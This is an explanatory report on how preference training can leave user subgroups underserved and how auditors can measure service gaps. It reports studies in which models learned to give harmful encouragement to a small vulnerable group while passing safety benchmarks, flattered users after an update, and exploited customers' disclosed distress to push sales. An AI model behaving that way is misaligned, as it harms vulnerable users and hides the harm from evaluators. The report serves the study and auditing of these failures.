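# Detecting user subgroups that preference-trained language models underserve

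## How preference training can leave some users badly served

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a passage. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer people well. Much of this further training is preference training, in which people compare answers and the developer tunes the model towards the kind they rated higher. Because developers pool many people's comparisons, a model can please its users on average and still serve some groups badly, such as people writing in a second language or specialists in a field. Researchers who look for such groups borrow most of their methods from medicine, where a drug that helps most patients may do nothing for others.

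### From comparisons to a tuned model

Preference training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a person who reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these judgements and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

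P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns a difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, developers fit the reward model by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons, which means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Because only differences between scores matter, adding ten points to every answer to a prompt does not change the sum. A score therefore ranks an answer against its rivals but doesn't show whether any of them was good.

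The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Practice has widened since this recipe became standard. Developers now also train on synthetic text generated from written statements of principle, though human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

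Suppose raters compare a short and a long answer to the same prompt. 80% of them prefer the short answer nine times in ten, and the other 20% prefer the long answer nine times in ten. The short answer then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the pooled comparisons. The reward model is trained without rater identities, so it fits a single score gap of about 1.05 in favor of the short answer. That gap is wrong for every rater, since the correct gap would be 2.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority.

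Tuning can then turn a lead for short answers into a model that almost always answers briefly. If the untuned model gives short and long answers equally often, the odds of a short answer after tuning are e^(1.05/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the untuned model. The model answers briefly 74% of the time with λ = 1 and more than 98% of the time with λ = 0.25. A model that always answers briefly gives members of the minority the length they prefer only 10% of the time.

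| How the model answers | Suits the majority | Suits the minority | Suits users on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Always long | 10% | 90% | 26% |
| Short or long at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fitted to each user | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Training has worked correctly here. The reward model predicts the pooled choices exactly, and "always short" has the best average of any policy that treats all users alike.

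### What pooling does to disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context: anything that affects people's judgements but that the reward model does not receive as input. When preference data do not record who is choosing, hidden context includes the rater's age, income, expertise and standard for judging answers. The paper proves that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, so it combines raters' preferences as a long-established voting rule does. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over the other answers available. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores.

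Preference comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose customers are mostly well off. Most of these customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to leave the grant out. To use invented numbers, if reading the information wastes the time of 80% of students, lowering their benefit by one point, and raises the benefit of the other 20% by twenty points, then including it raises average benefit by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, even though it loses four comparisons in five.

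Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that pooling does not cause this harm when the disagreement is random noise of the same kind around every answer, because the Borda ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. The harm arises when some answers divide people and others do not. They also proved that, in general, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it gets. They do not recommend simply giving more weight to strong feelings, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

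Pooled data still contain some evidence of the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that return a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and computed how much of the variation in scores the text explains. In one version of the method, that share was 0.89 for comparisons where raters judged helpfulness and 0.77 where they judged harmlessness, but 0.53 for the two sets combined. A developer can learn from such a drop that people are judging by different standards, but needs some information about those people to tell who uses which standard.

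Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, also points out that a user in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. Gârbacea proposes fitting a model to each user (the last row of the table), which works to the extent that the model can tell users apart.

The direct evidence for the averaging effect is weaker than the mathematical argument. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated three groups of 20 raters, who favoured concise, detailed or technical answers, and fitted one reward model to all of them. The model agreed with the best-served group 56% of the time and with the other two 40% to 41% of the time. They describe this as a majority drowning out minorities, but the groups were the same size.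 The model's overall accuracy was also 47%, slightly worse than chance, which suggests a poor fit as much as unfairness.

### Raters who differ from the users

The discussion so far has assumed that raters are a fair sample of users, but often they are not. Gârbacea, summarizing earlier studies, notes that preference datasets come predominantly from English-speaking, Western and educated people, while the models serve people in hundreds of languages. Evidence from real raters on the effects of this mismatch comes later in the report.

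Suppose half of the users in the example prefer long answers, but only a fifth of the raters do. The always-short model still scores 74% on the developer's data, but among users it suits only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. If four fifths of users prefer long answers, it suits 26%. Averaging over a representative sample underserves a minority, but with a skewed sample the underserved group can be most of the user base, even if the reward model adds no bias of its own. Testing the reward model on new comparisons from the same pool of raters would not reveal the problem, because those comparisons have the same skew.

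### Feedback that rewards harm to a few

Developers can also tune a model on its users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, so the model can learn to answer different people differently. When the ratings come from paid raters, who usually reveal nothing personal, training can only find answers that please raters in general.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained for safety, over several rounds on feedback from simulated users played by other language models. In a setting that resembled therapy, most of these users rewarded sound advice. A few, whose background suggested that they relied heavily on the chatbot, rewarded being encouraged to do things that would harm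 them. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to those few and appropriate advice to everyone else, even when the vulnerable users made up only 2% of the population. The effect persisted when the background did not describe these users as gullible.

Public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not detect the harmful behaviour. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on them as it had before training. A rate measured over all users can hide this kind of harm. If every vulnerable user received a harmful answer and nobody else did, the overall rate would be only 2%. A test set without the cues that trigger the behaviour could miss it entirely. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

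Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, and they built the perverse incentive into them. Their result shows that a model can learn in training to identify and exploit a very small group of users if those users' feedback rewards this behavior, but it doesn't measure how common such feedback is.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model praised a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Sharma and colleagues used an automated classifier on 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated,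 those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Users who do not know they have been misled will not report it in a rating, and approval was still above average where the transcript suggested that a user had come to believe something false. Approval fell well below average where users had acted on the assistant's judgement, often with signs of regret.

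Sharma and colleagues then checked whether a reward model would pass on this incentive. For each of 360 synthetic prompts designed to elicit problematic answers, they sampled 32 answers and used a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among them. Selecting more strongly for the reward model's preferences did not change the rate of problematic answers much. Real feedback therefore contains the incentive behind the 2% result, but this reward model did not amplify it. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether the model would treat vulnerable users differently from others.

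Vulnerable users can also be badly served for reasons unrelated to preference training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal, as a business might in its chat assistant's instructions, and 12 of them used a customer's disclosed distress or money trouble to push the sale. The cause in that case was the instruction, so an auditor who finds that a group is badly served still has to find out why.

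### Guarantees for the average and for each group

How much does pooling cost users as a whole? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost as distortion: the best average benefit that any single policy could give the population, divided by the average benefit that the trained model gives. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users get half of what they could have had. Part of the loss is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, then every method has some population on which its distortion is at least

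(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

where β measures how faithfully choices follow benefit. At β = 1 this floor is 1.08. At β = 5, where people almost never choose a far worse answer, it is about 2.5. More faithful choices make the worst case worse because they hide intensity: someone who always picks the slightly better answer looks the same as someone who desperately needs it. For RLHF with the usual penalty for drift, Gölz and colleagues found populations on which the distortion grows exponentially with β.

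*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) narrowed this criticism of the standard method. It traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and the answers that the starting model tends to produce. When the two match, the distortion of RLHF (with a cap on the rewards) grows only in proportion to β, which is the best achievable up to a constant factor. When they differ, the loss also grows with the size of the mismatch, but moderately unless the mismatch is extreme. Diverse preferences alone therefore don't usually cause a severe loss of average utility.

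This is reassuring only about averages. In the example of short and long answers, the always-short model has a distortion of exactly 1, but it suits the minority only one time in ten.

One response is to train the reward model under a constraint that it match human choices about equally well in every group, as *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) does. This helps where the reward model was simply less accurate for some people. But where groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, a reward model that has no information about who is asking can match both groups' choices equally well only by giving the two answers the same score, as in the coin-toss row of the table.

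*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that lets a model's answers depend on the user's groups. It takes a list of groups, which may overlap, and one comparison from each of T users. With high probability, it learns a policy such that no group on the list prefers any fixed mix of answers by more than a small margin. For each group, the worst-case distortion then approaches the same floor that Gölz and colleagues derived for the whole population, and it can approach 1 if the group's members agree on a favourite answer. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√(T × p), where p is the group's share of users. Achieving the same margin for a group that makes up 1% of users therefore takes a training sample with fifty times as many users as for a group that makes up half. Adding groups to the list only slightly increases the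 number of users needed. The guarantee applies only to groups listed in advance, and only if the system knows a user's membership when it answers.

Brodkey and colleagues tried the group-aware method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Two methods that learned one policy for everybody raised average benefit above what people would get from coffees handed out at random, but lowered it for several of the groups. The worst-served group fared worse under the main population-wide method, with an average distortion of 1.28, than under random service (1.12) or the group-aware method (1.08). In a companion study with machine-generated ratings of six answers to a science question, random service came out worst, at 1.74 against 1.36 for population-wide training. This was partly because two of the answers were wrong,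 and training on everyone's preferences helps every group when some answers are bad for all of them. The coffee result needs some caution because the researchers chose its groups by judgement after seeing part of the data, and their population-wide methods combine comparisons by a different rule from Bradley and Terry's.

### Sampling error and fair comparison

Theory can identify how a group might lose out, but data are needed to tell whether a given model underserves a given group, and data on a few hundred people can be misleading. Suppose an auditor surveys 100 users who write in a second language and finds that the model's answer suited 60 of them, compared with 296 of 400 other users, or 74%. The gap is 14 percentage points. A different sample of 500 people would have given a somewhat different gap. This variation between random samples is called sampling error.

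The standard error estimates the typical size of the sampling error. For a proportion p among n people it is √(p(1 − p)/n), here 4.9 points for the smaller group and 2.2 for the larger. The standard error of the gap is √(4.9² + 2.2²) ≈ 5.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 3.5 to 24.5 points. Across repeated samples, about 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true value. With only 25 second-language users and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −6 to 34 points, too wide to tell whether the group is worse served at all.

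A p value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the true gap were zero. For the survey of 500, it is about 0.009. Because the calculation assumes that there is no real gap, it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true, though people often misread the figure as a 0.9% chance that the finding is a fluke.

These quantities cover only chance variation in whatever the researcher sampled. Jiang and colleagues tested nine open models given an open sales instruction. They estimate that a customer's disclosed distress raised the rate of exploitative replies by 6.7 points more than a matched statement of calm did, with a 95% interval from 5.2 to 8.2. They obtained the interval by repeatedly redrawing their test scenarios at random, so it reflects how much the result depends on which scenarios they included. It doesn't measure whether real customers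 write like the invented ones.

Self-selection can also bias preference data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Ratings of technical answers then come disproportionately from people who like them, and a reward model may wrongly predict that everyone does. Comparing two models by the ratings of the people who chose each one creates the same problem, which can be avoided by assigning users to models at random. Each user has two potential outcomes, one under each model, but only one can be observed at a time. Random assignment makes the two groups of users similar, apart from sampling error, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the effect of switching models, both overall and within a subgroup. Researchers cannot randomly assign a first language or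 an age, though, so a gap between second-language users and everyone else may still reflect the questions they ask as well as the answers they get.

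## Deciding what counts as underserved

An auditor who reports that a model underserves second-language users could mean that they get worse results than other users, that they gained less than others when the developer changed models, or that the model answers the same request worse when it has information about who is asking. These claims need different data, and any one can be true when the other two are false. Designers of medical trials avoid this ambiguity by writing down an estimand, an exact description of the effect they want to estimate. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, lists the parts of an estimand: the population, the treatments, the outcome, the summary measure (such as a difference or a ratio) and a rule for events after the trial starts, such as patients stopping the drug. An estimand for an audit might specify second-language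 users, two models, task completion, a difference in percentage points and a rule for users who give up halfway.

### The service gap, the conditional effect and the cue effect

Let Y be a user's outcome, here 1 if the model met the request and 0 if it did not, and let E stand for an average. The service gap between group A and group B is

E[Y | A] − E[Y | B]

where the bar means "among". The gap describes the results that two groups got from one model and makes no claim about the cause.

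The conditional effect compares two models for the same kind of user:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Y(1) is the outcome a user would have with the new model, Y(0) is the outcome with the comparison model, and x is the user's traits. The effect τ(x) is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among users with traits x. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, use the same symbol for the effect of a drug on patients with traits x. The difference τ(A) − τ(B), called the interaction, is how much more group A gains from the switch than group B does. Auditors can compute τ(x) for groups they have named, or they can search for traits for which it is low, using methods described later in this report.

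The cue effect holds the model and the request fixed and changes only the signs of who is asking:

E[Y(cue A) − Y(cue B)]

This formula comes from research on discrimination. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) study prosecutors who read a police report and decide whether to press charges. They define the effect of race as E[Y(b) − Y(w)], the change in the charging rate if the same reports had described people as Black instead of white. Researchers can't change a person's race in an experiment, but they can change a word or a name in a file. Gaebler and colleagues note that this effect corresponds closely to what lawyers call disparate treatment.

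In an invented example, users send simple and hard requests. The new model succeeds on 90% of simple requests and 60% of hard ones, whoever sends them, and the comparison model succeeds on 80% and 58%. Simple requests make up 80% of group A's requests and 30% of group B's.

| | Simple requests | Hard requests | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 90% | 60% | 84.0% | 69.0% | 15.0 points |
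| Comparison model | 80% | 58% | 75.6% | 64.6% | 11.0 points |
| Gain from switching | 10 points | 2 points | 8.4 points | 4.4 points | 4.0 points |

Switching to the new model left group B better off but widened the service gap from 11 points to 15, because group B gained 4 points less than group A. The cue effect is zero because neither model responds differently to the same request depending on who sent it.

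The interaction depends on which traits X contains. If X is the group alone, B gains about half as much as A. If X also includes the type of request, the interaction disappears, because in both groups simple requests gain 10 points and hard ones gain 2. Group B does gain less overall, but this is because more of its requests are hard, and the new model improved little on those.

Medicine makes a similar distinction between patients' traits. In *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a prognostic trait affects how patients fare under any treatment, while a predictive trait changes how much a particular treatment helps. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* warns doctors not to choose a treatment based on a marker of severe disease unless the treatment's effect has been shown to vary with that marker. An auditor would make the same mistake by seeing group B's 69% and recommending that B return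 to the old model, which would serve B worse.

### Splitting a gap into request mix and unequal service

Economists who study wage gaps have long used a formula, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to separate what two groups bring from how each is rewarded for it. For an audit, let p(k) be the share of a group's requests that are of type k, and m(k) the model's success rate on that type for that group. Then the service gap equals

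Σ [p_A(k) − p_B(k)] × m_A(k) + Σ p_B(k) × [m_A(k) − m_B(k)]

where Σ adds up over the types of request. The first sum is the part due to the mix of requests, and the second is the part due to worse service for the same request. In the example, the mix accounts for (0.8 − 0.3) × 90 + (0.2 − 0.7) × 60 = 15 points, which is the whole gap.

Now suppose that the new model succeeds on only 80% of B's simple requests and 55% of its hard ones, perhaps because it misreads B's phrasing. B's success rate falls to 62.5%, and the gap grows to 21.5 points. The formula assigns 15 of these to the mix and 6.5 to worse service. But it could equally well use B's success rates in the first sum and A's mix in the second, which would assign 12.5 points to the mix and 9 to worse service. The 6.5 points are what B would gain on its own requests if the model served it as well as A, while the 9 points are what A would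 lose on its own requests if the model served it as badly as B. An auditor concerned with group B has some reason to prefer the 6.5, but Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, see no general reason to choose one calculation over the other.

The choice of whose success rates to use can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose users ask for either prose or code, and group A asks for prose 80% of the time while group B does so 30% of the time. The model succeeds on 90% of A's prose requests and 60% of A's code requests, but on 55% of B's prose requests and 70% of B's code requests. Using A's success rates, the difference in what the groups ask for explains 15 points of the 18.5-point gap in overall success. Using B's success rates, it explains −7.5 points, because B would do even worse with A's mix of requests.

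Quintero and colleagues found such reversals in hospital data. Among intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. The patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of this gap with women as the reference group and −0.7 points with men, although the negative figure could have been due to chance. The researchers repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the data. At least one part of the gap changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a large pretrained neural network, so using a more flexible model did not remove the problem. Most of these reversals could have been noise, but 2 with linear regression and 19 with the neural network were statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers advise analysts to always report both directions.

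Giving every group the same tasks removes the part of a performance gap that comes from differences in task mix. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) did this with simulated users of different temperaments. On the same 132 customer-service tasks, one model, Astra, succeeded in 94.7% of conversations with self-doubting users and 72.0% with users who kept asking for reasons. *PersonaChatBench* selected this contrast as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of the typical gap, but differences in what users wanted done cannot explain the 23-point gap because the tasks were identical.

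With real users, the mix of requests can matter a lot. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, found that the topic of an earlier conversation predicted a model's later advice much better than the user's traits did. But a gap caused by the mix may still be worth fixing. If group B mostly needs help with hard requests, a developer who improves the model only on simple ones is choosing to serve other users over B. The split also depends on how requests are categorized. If B's "hard" requests are harder than A's, the second sum will count that difference in difficulty as unequal service.

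Averages can also hide unequal service. If the model serves B worse on hard requests and better on simple ones, the differences may cancel, making the second sum zero. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits an algorithm's performance drop in a new setting into the same two parts, then checks whether either part is much larger in some subgroup than on average.

### When users write their own requests

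When user groups send different mixes of requests, an auditor who infers causes from the data can mistake an effect of the user for an effect of the question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's medical experts again provide an example, here with invented numbers. Experts prefer a technical answer to a plain one 80% of the time, and other users 30% of the time, whatever the question. Experts write 90% of the niche medical questions and 10% of the everyday ones. Technical answers then win 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75% of the comparisons on niche questions and 35% on everyday questions. They win more often on niche questions only because experts ask most of them. A non-expert parent asking about a child's rare disease would still prefer the plain answer 70% of the time, so the auditor would be wrong to conclude that niche questions call for technical answers.

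This is confounding, because the user's expertise influences both the question and the judgement. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose assigning prompts at random or, failing that, recording the user's relevant traits, C, and comparing judgements only among users with the same C. In the example, an auditor who knew who the experts were would find that the kind of question made no difference within either group.

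Such an adjustment works only if some non-experts have asked niche questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state this overlap condition as

0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′ | C = c) < 1

where X is the prompt and Y and Y′ are the two answers. Whatever kind of user c describes, every combination of prompt and answers must have had some chance of reaching them. No dataset satisfies this literally, because most prompts occur only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore ask for overlap in the features that drive people's judgements, such as topic, tone or length.

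Researchers tested how reward models perform when judges with different goals see no overlapping types of prompt. They used comparisons in which each judge cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness. In the original data, judges of helpfulness saw only requests for assistance, and judges of harmlessness saw only prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers trained three reward models on these comparisons, with the judge's goal as an input, and tested them on the opposite pairings of judge and prompt. Accuracy fell to just below 55%, where guessing gives 50%. It rose as the researchers mixed more of the opposite pairings into the training data. A design that discouraged the model from using the type of prompt as a shortcut also helped, but only when the training data had some overlap.

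The decomposition has the same weakness. If group B sent only hard requests, an auditor could apply A's success rates to B's requests but not B's rates to A's, because nobody would know how well the model handles simple requests from B. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with this by comparing performance only on the kinds of input that both populations have. It splits the performance gap into three parts. One comes from unequal performance on these shared inputs, and the other two come from how each population's inputs differ from the shared ones. When the populations share few kinds of input, most of the gap falls into those other two parts, which cannot separate worse service from a different mix of requests.

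Users who are randomly assigned a model still write their own requests. In a randomized trial of the two models in the table, group B would again gain 4 points less than group A. That difference would correctly estimate the interaction between model and group, but it would not show that belonging to B caused the smaller gain.

An analyst can also adjust for too much. Gaebler and colleagues require the facts that an analyst holds fixed to come before the decision-maker perceives the person's race. Under the same rule, a chat audit can adjust for the user's first message but not for later ones, because those respond to the model's earlier replies. Gaebler and colleagues also show that researchers can measure bias in prosecutors' charging decisions even if the police made biased arrests. But that result applies only to people who were arrested, and a chat log likewise contains only people who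 kept using the model. If poor service drove many second-language users away, the success rate among those who stayed would not reveal it.

### Choosing the comparison model

A conditional effect is always relative to another model. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks trial designers to justify their choice of comparison because a poor one distorts the result. For example, a drug looks better than it is if the comparison group gets too low a dose of the rival drug. An auditor can compare the assistant with an earlier version, a competitor's model or a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training).

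Comparing a model with an earlier version shows whether an update helped or hurt each group. It rarely shows why, since developers often change the training data, model size and instructions in the same release.

Comparing a model with another provider's can show whether a group could get better service elsewhere, but only if both models receive the same requests or users are assigned to one at random. Ordinary logs are not enough, because people choose a service for what they think it does well, and its success rate partly reflects what they ask of it. In the conversations collected in *ShareChat* (2025), 63% of requests to Perplexity sought information, compared with 34% of requests to ChatGPT, while Claude had the largest share of technical questions. Even a fair comparison between providers cannot show whether preference training caused a difference in service, because the two models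 differ in almost every other way too.

To show that preference training caused a subgroup to be underserved, an auditor needs the checkpoint from just before that training. Auditors often use the base model instead, which has only learned to continue text. This is misleading because most developers apply supervised fine-tuning before preference training, teaching the model to imitate example answers, so a comparison with the base model mixes the effects of both stages.

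Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested models at each stage of training by having them guess a secret word from transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian English speakers playing a word game. The accuracy gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point in the base models to as much as 17.1 in the fully trained ones. Most of the change came before preference training, which a comparison of only the first and last models would not show. Supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers, and preference training then changed it much less. The base models guessed only 5% to 8% of the words, so their small gap reflects poor performance for speakers of every dialect rather than fairness.

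Later work has found the same pattern for a different bias. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) followed the open model Olmo through its training and found that age bias in its hiring judgements worsened during supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed during preference training. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compared only base and finished models. In all five model families, the finished model favoured American over British English more than the base model did, but the comparison could not show which training stage was responsible.

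Preference training sometimes plays a larger part. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far 10 open models adapted their English to the user's at each training stage. A score of 0 means no adaptation, and 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do. For British spelling, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after preference training, so the two stages contributed about equally to the decline. For African American English, the same model scored only 0.022 as a base model and was already near zero after supervised fine-tuning, so preference training could lower the score very little. Kou and colleagues leave it to the speakers of a variety to decide whether they want replies in it, so a low score does not necessarily mean poor service.

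They also looked at which replies each round of training made more likely, in case uniform answers hid unequal treatment. In all 10 models, preference training favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. However, they devised this test after registering their plans, and the analysis they had planned gave a clear result for only 2 of the 10 models.

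A checkpoint comparison still tests one developer's preference data as a whole. To find out which features of the data matter, researchers have to change the data and repeat the training. Kou and colleagues did this with a small model, adding comparisons in which the winning answer was in African American English or Singlish. Adding up to 20,000 comparisons (14% of the total) made no detectable difference. With 60,000 (a third of the total), the model adapted more to its users in all four training runs, but the increase ranged from 0.023 to 0.090, so an auditor with a single run could misjudge the size of the effect by a factor of about four.

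Outsiders often cannot make these comparisons. Meta did not release the intermediate checkpoint of Llama 2 Chat, so Ryan and colleagues could not separate the effects of its training stages. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, who had access to the company's own checkpoints, reported in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) that harmful stereotyping linked to users' names was roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning than before. Preference training can evidently narrow some differences in how models treat users, so an audit should be able to detect reductions as well as increases.

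### Differences in points and in ratios

Suppose an update cuts the failure rate from 40% to 30% in group C and from 10% to 5% in group D. C gained more in percentage points (10 against 5), but D gained more in relative terms, because its failures fell by half and C's by a quarter. If the auditor compares relative changes in success rates instead, C gained more, since its success rate rose by about 17% (from 60% to 70%) and D's by about 6% (from 90% to 95%). Whether the gap between the groups narrowed also depends on the measure. The difference in failure rates fell from 30 points to 25, but C's failure rate went from four times D's to six times.

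Whether a treatment works equally well in two groups can depend on the scale used to measure its effect. In an example from Colnet and colleagues, a treatment for high blood pressure multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in patients at both mild and moderate risk. This meant 6 fewer strokes per 1,000 people in the mild group and 80 fewer in the moderate group.

Treatment effects often vary between groups of patients on the absolute scale but not on the relative one. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 analyses that sorted trial patients by their predicted risk. In 23 of them, researchers claimed that the treatment's effect varied, and in 13 of those 23 it varied only on the absolute scale. The guidelines used as the review's standard recommend looking at both scales, but give more weight to absolute effects when patients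 and doctors choose a treatment. The same reasoning applies to chat assistants, because a user benefits from each extra request that succeeds, however rare failures were before.

Readers are easily swayed by the scale they see. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* (Harper, King and Young, 2013) describes an experiment in which 40 students saw death rates in two populations before and after a health programme. In some scenarios, the difference between the populations shrank while the ratio grew. When the students also saw a chart of the ratio, 70% of their answers were that inequality had increased, compared with 25% when they saw a chart of the difference, even though the death rates were shown in both cases. An audit report should therefore give each group's success rate under each model, as the table above does, and say in advance which scale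 its main claim will use.

### Matching the question to the decision

A developer deciding where to improve a model should start with the service gap, which includes every cause of a group's poor results, and then split it into the part due to the mix of requests the group makes and the part due to unequal service for the same request. The first part calls for better performance on the requests the group makes, which will also help anyone else who makes them. The second part points to a problem with how the model interprets or responds to the group's requests, such as trouble with the group's phrasing.

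The choice between two models depends on τ(x). In the example, group B should get the new model even though it gains less than A. The 4-point interaction would affect the decision only if the two groups fell on opposite sides of a threshold. For example, if the new model cost more to run and the developer thought a gain of at least 5 points was needed to justify the expense, only A would qualify. Selby and colleagues apply a similar test to trials, counting a difference in effects as clinically important if it could justify treating some patients differently from others.

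The cue effect suits an investigation of discrimination, although zero is not always the right target. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that some facts depend on who is asking, such as compulsory military service in the United States, which applies to men and not to women. A cue effect of zero also does not show that a group is well served. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping the name on a request misses differences in what groups ask about and how they write, and in the invented example such a difference produced the entire 15-point gap. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that the result can also depend on whether the cue is a name, a dialect or a stated identity.

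Whether preference training itself left a group underserved depends on τ(x), measured against the checkpoint just before that training. A group with a lower τ(x) than others benefited less from the training. If its τ(x) is negative, the training made the model worse for that group, even if the average user gained.

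## Measuring how well each user was served

The service gap, the conditional effect and the cue effect are all differences in the outcome Y, which in the examples so far was whether the model met the request. An auditor can measure this by asking the user, checking the answer, seeing what the user managed to do with it, or having another model judge it. These methods can lead to different conclusions about which group is worse served.

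### What each outcome misses

If a user asks how to appeal against a rejected housing benefit claim and then rates the answer, the rating shows how much they liked it, but users often cannot tell whether advice is sound. Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval even when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. If the user instead chooses between two answers, the choice shows which one they preferred, but both may have been useless.

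An auditor can instead check whether the answer gives the right deadline and form. This works only for questions with a known answer, and it doesn't measure whether the user understood. A correct answer in legal English scores the same for a lawyer as for someone who reads English with difficulty. Refusals are easy to count, and auditors often compare them across simulated users. But some refusals are right, and a model can fail people without refusing.

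Task completion, such as whether the user filed the appeal, is closer to what the user wanted. But it also depends on the user's time, skill and persistence. People who get poor answers may still finish by trying again or asking a friend, so the auditor should also record how much effort the task took. Later welfare is closer still, and includes whether the appeal succeeded and whether the user could now handle the next one alone. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, argue that researchers should study effects on productivity, learning and decision-making, including the risk that people lose skills by relying on a model. For example, a student who has a model write an essay has finished the task but may have learned nothing. However, welfare takes months to measure, and so many other things affect it that a study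 needs many users to detect the model's effect.

Reward-model scores and evaluations from a judge model (a language model prompted to evaluate answers) cost little enough to collect for every conversation. But they are predictions of what people would say, and can be less accurate for some groups than for others.

### Why ratings are hard to compare across people

*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes two habits that distort survey ratings: where a person centres the scale (the "shifter") and how much of its range they use (the "stretcher"). The researchers gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. The workers used the scales in substantially different ways, and the differences were correlated with demographic traits. Two groups can therefore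 give different average ratings to identical service. Both habits could also affect the sliding-scale ratings in PRISM, a large dataset of people's conversations with language models.

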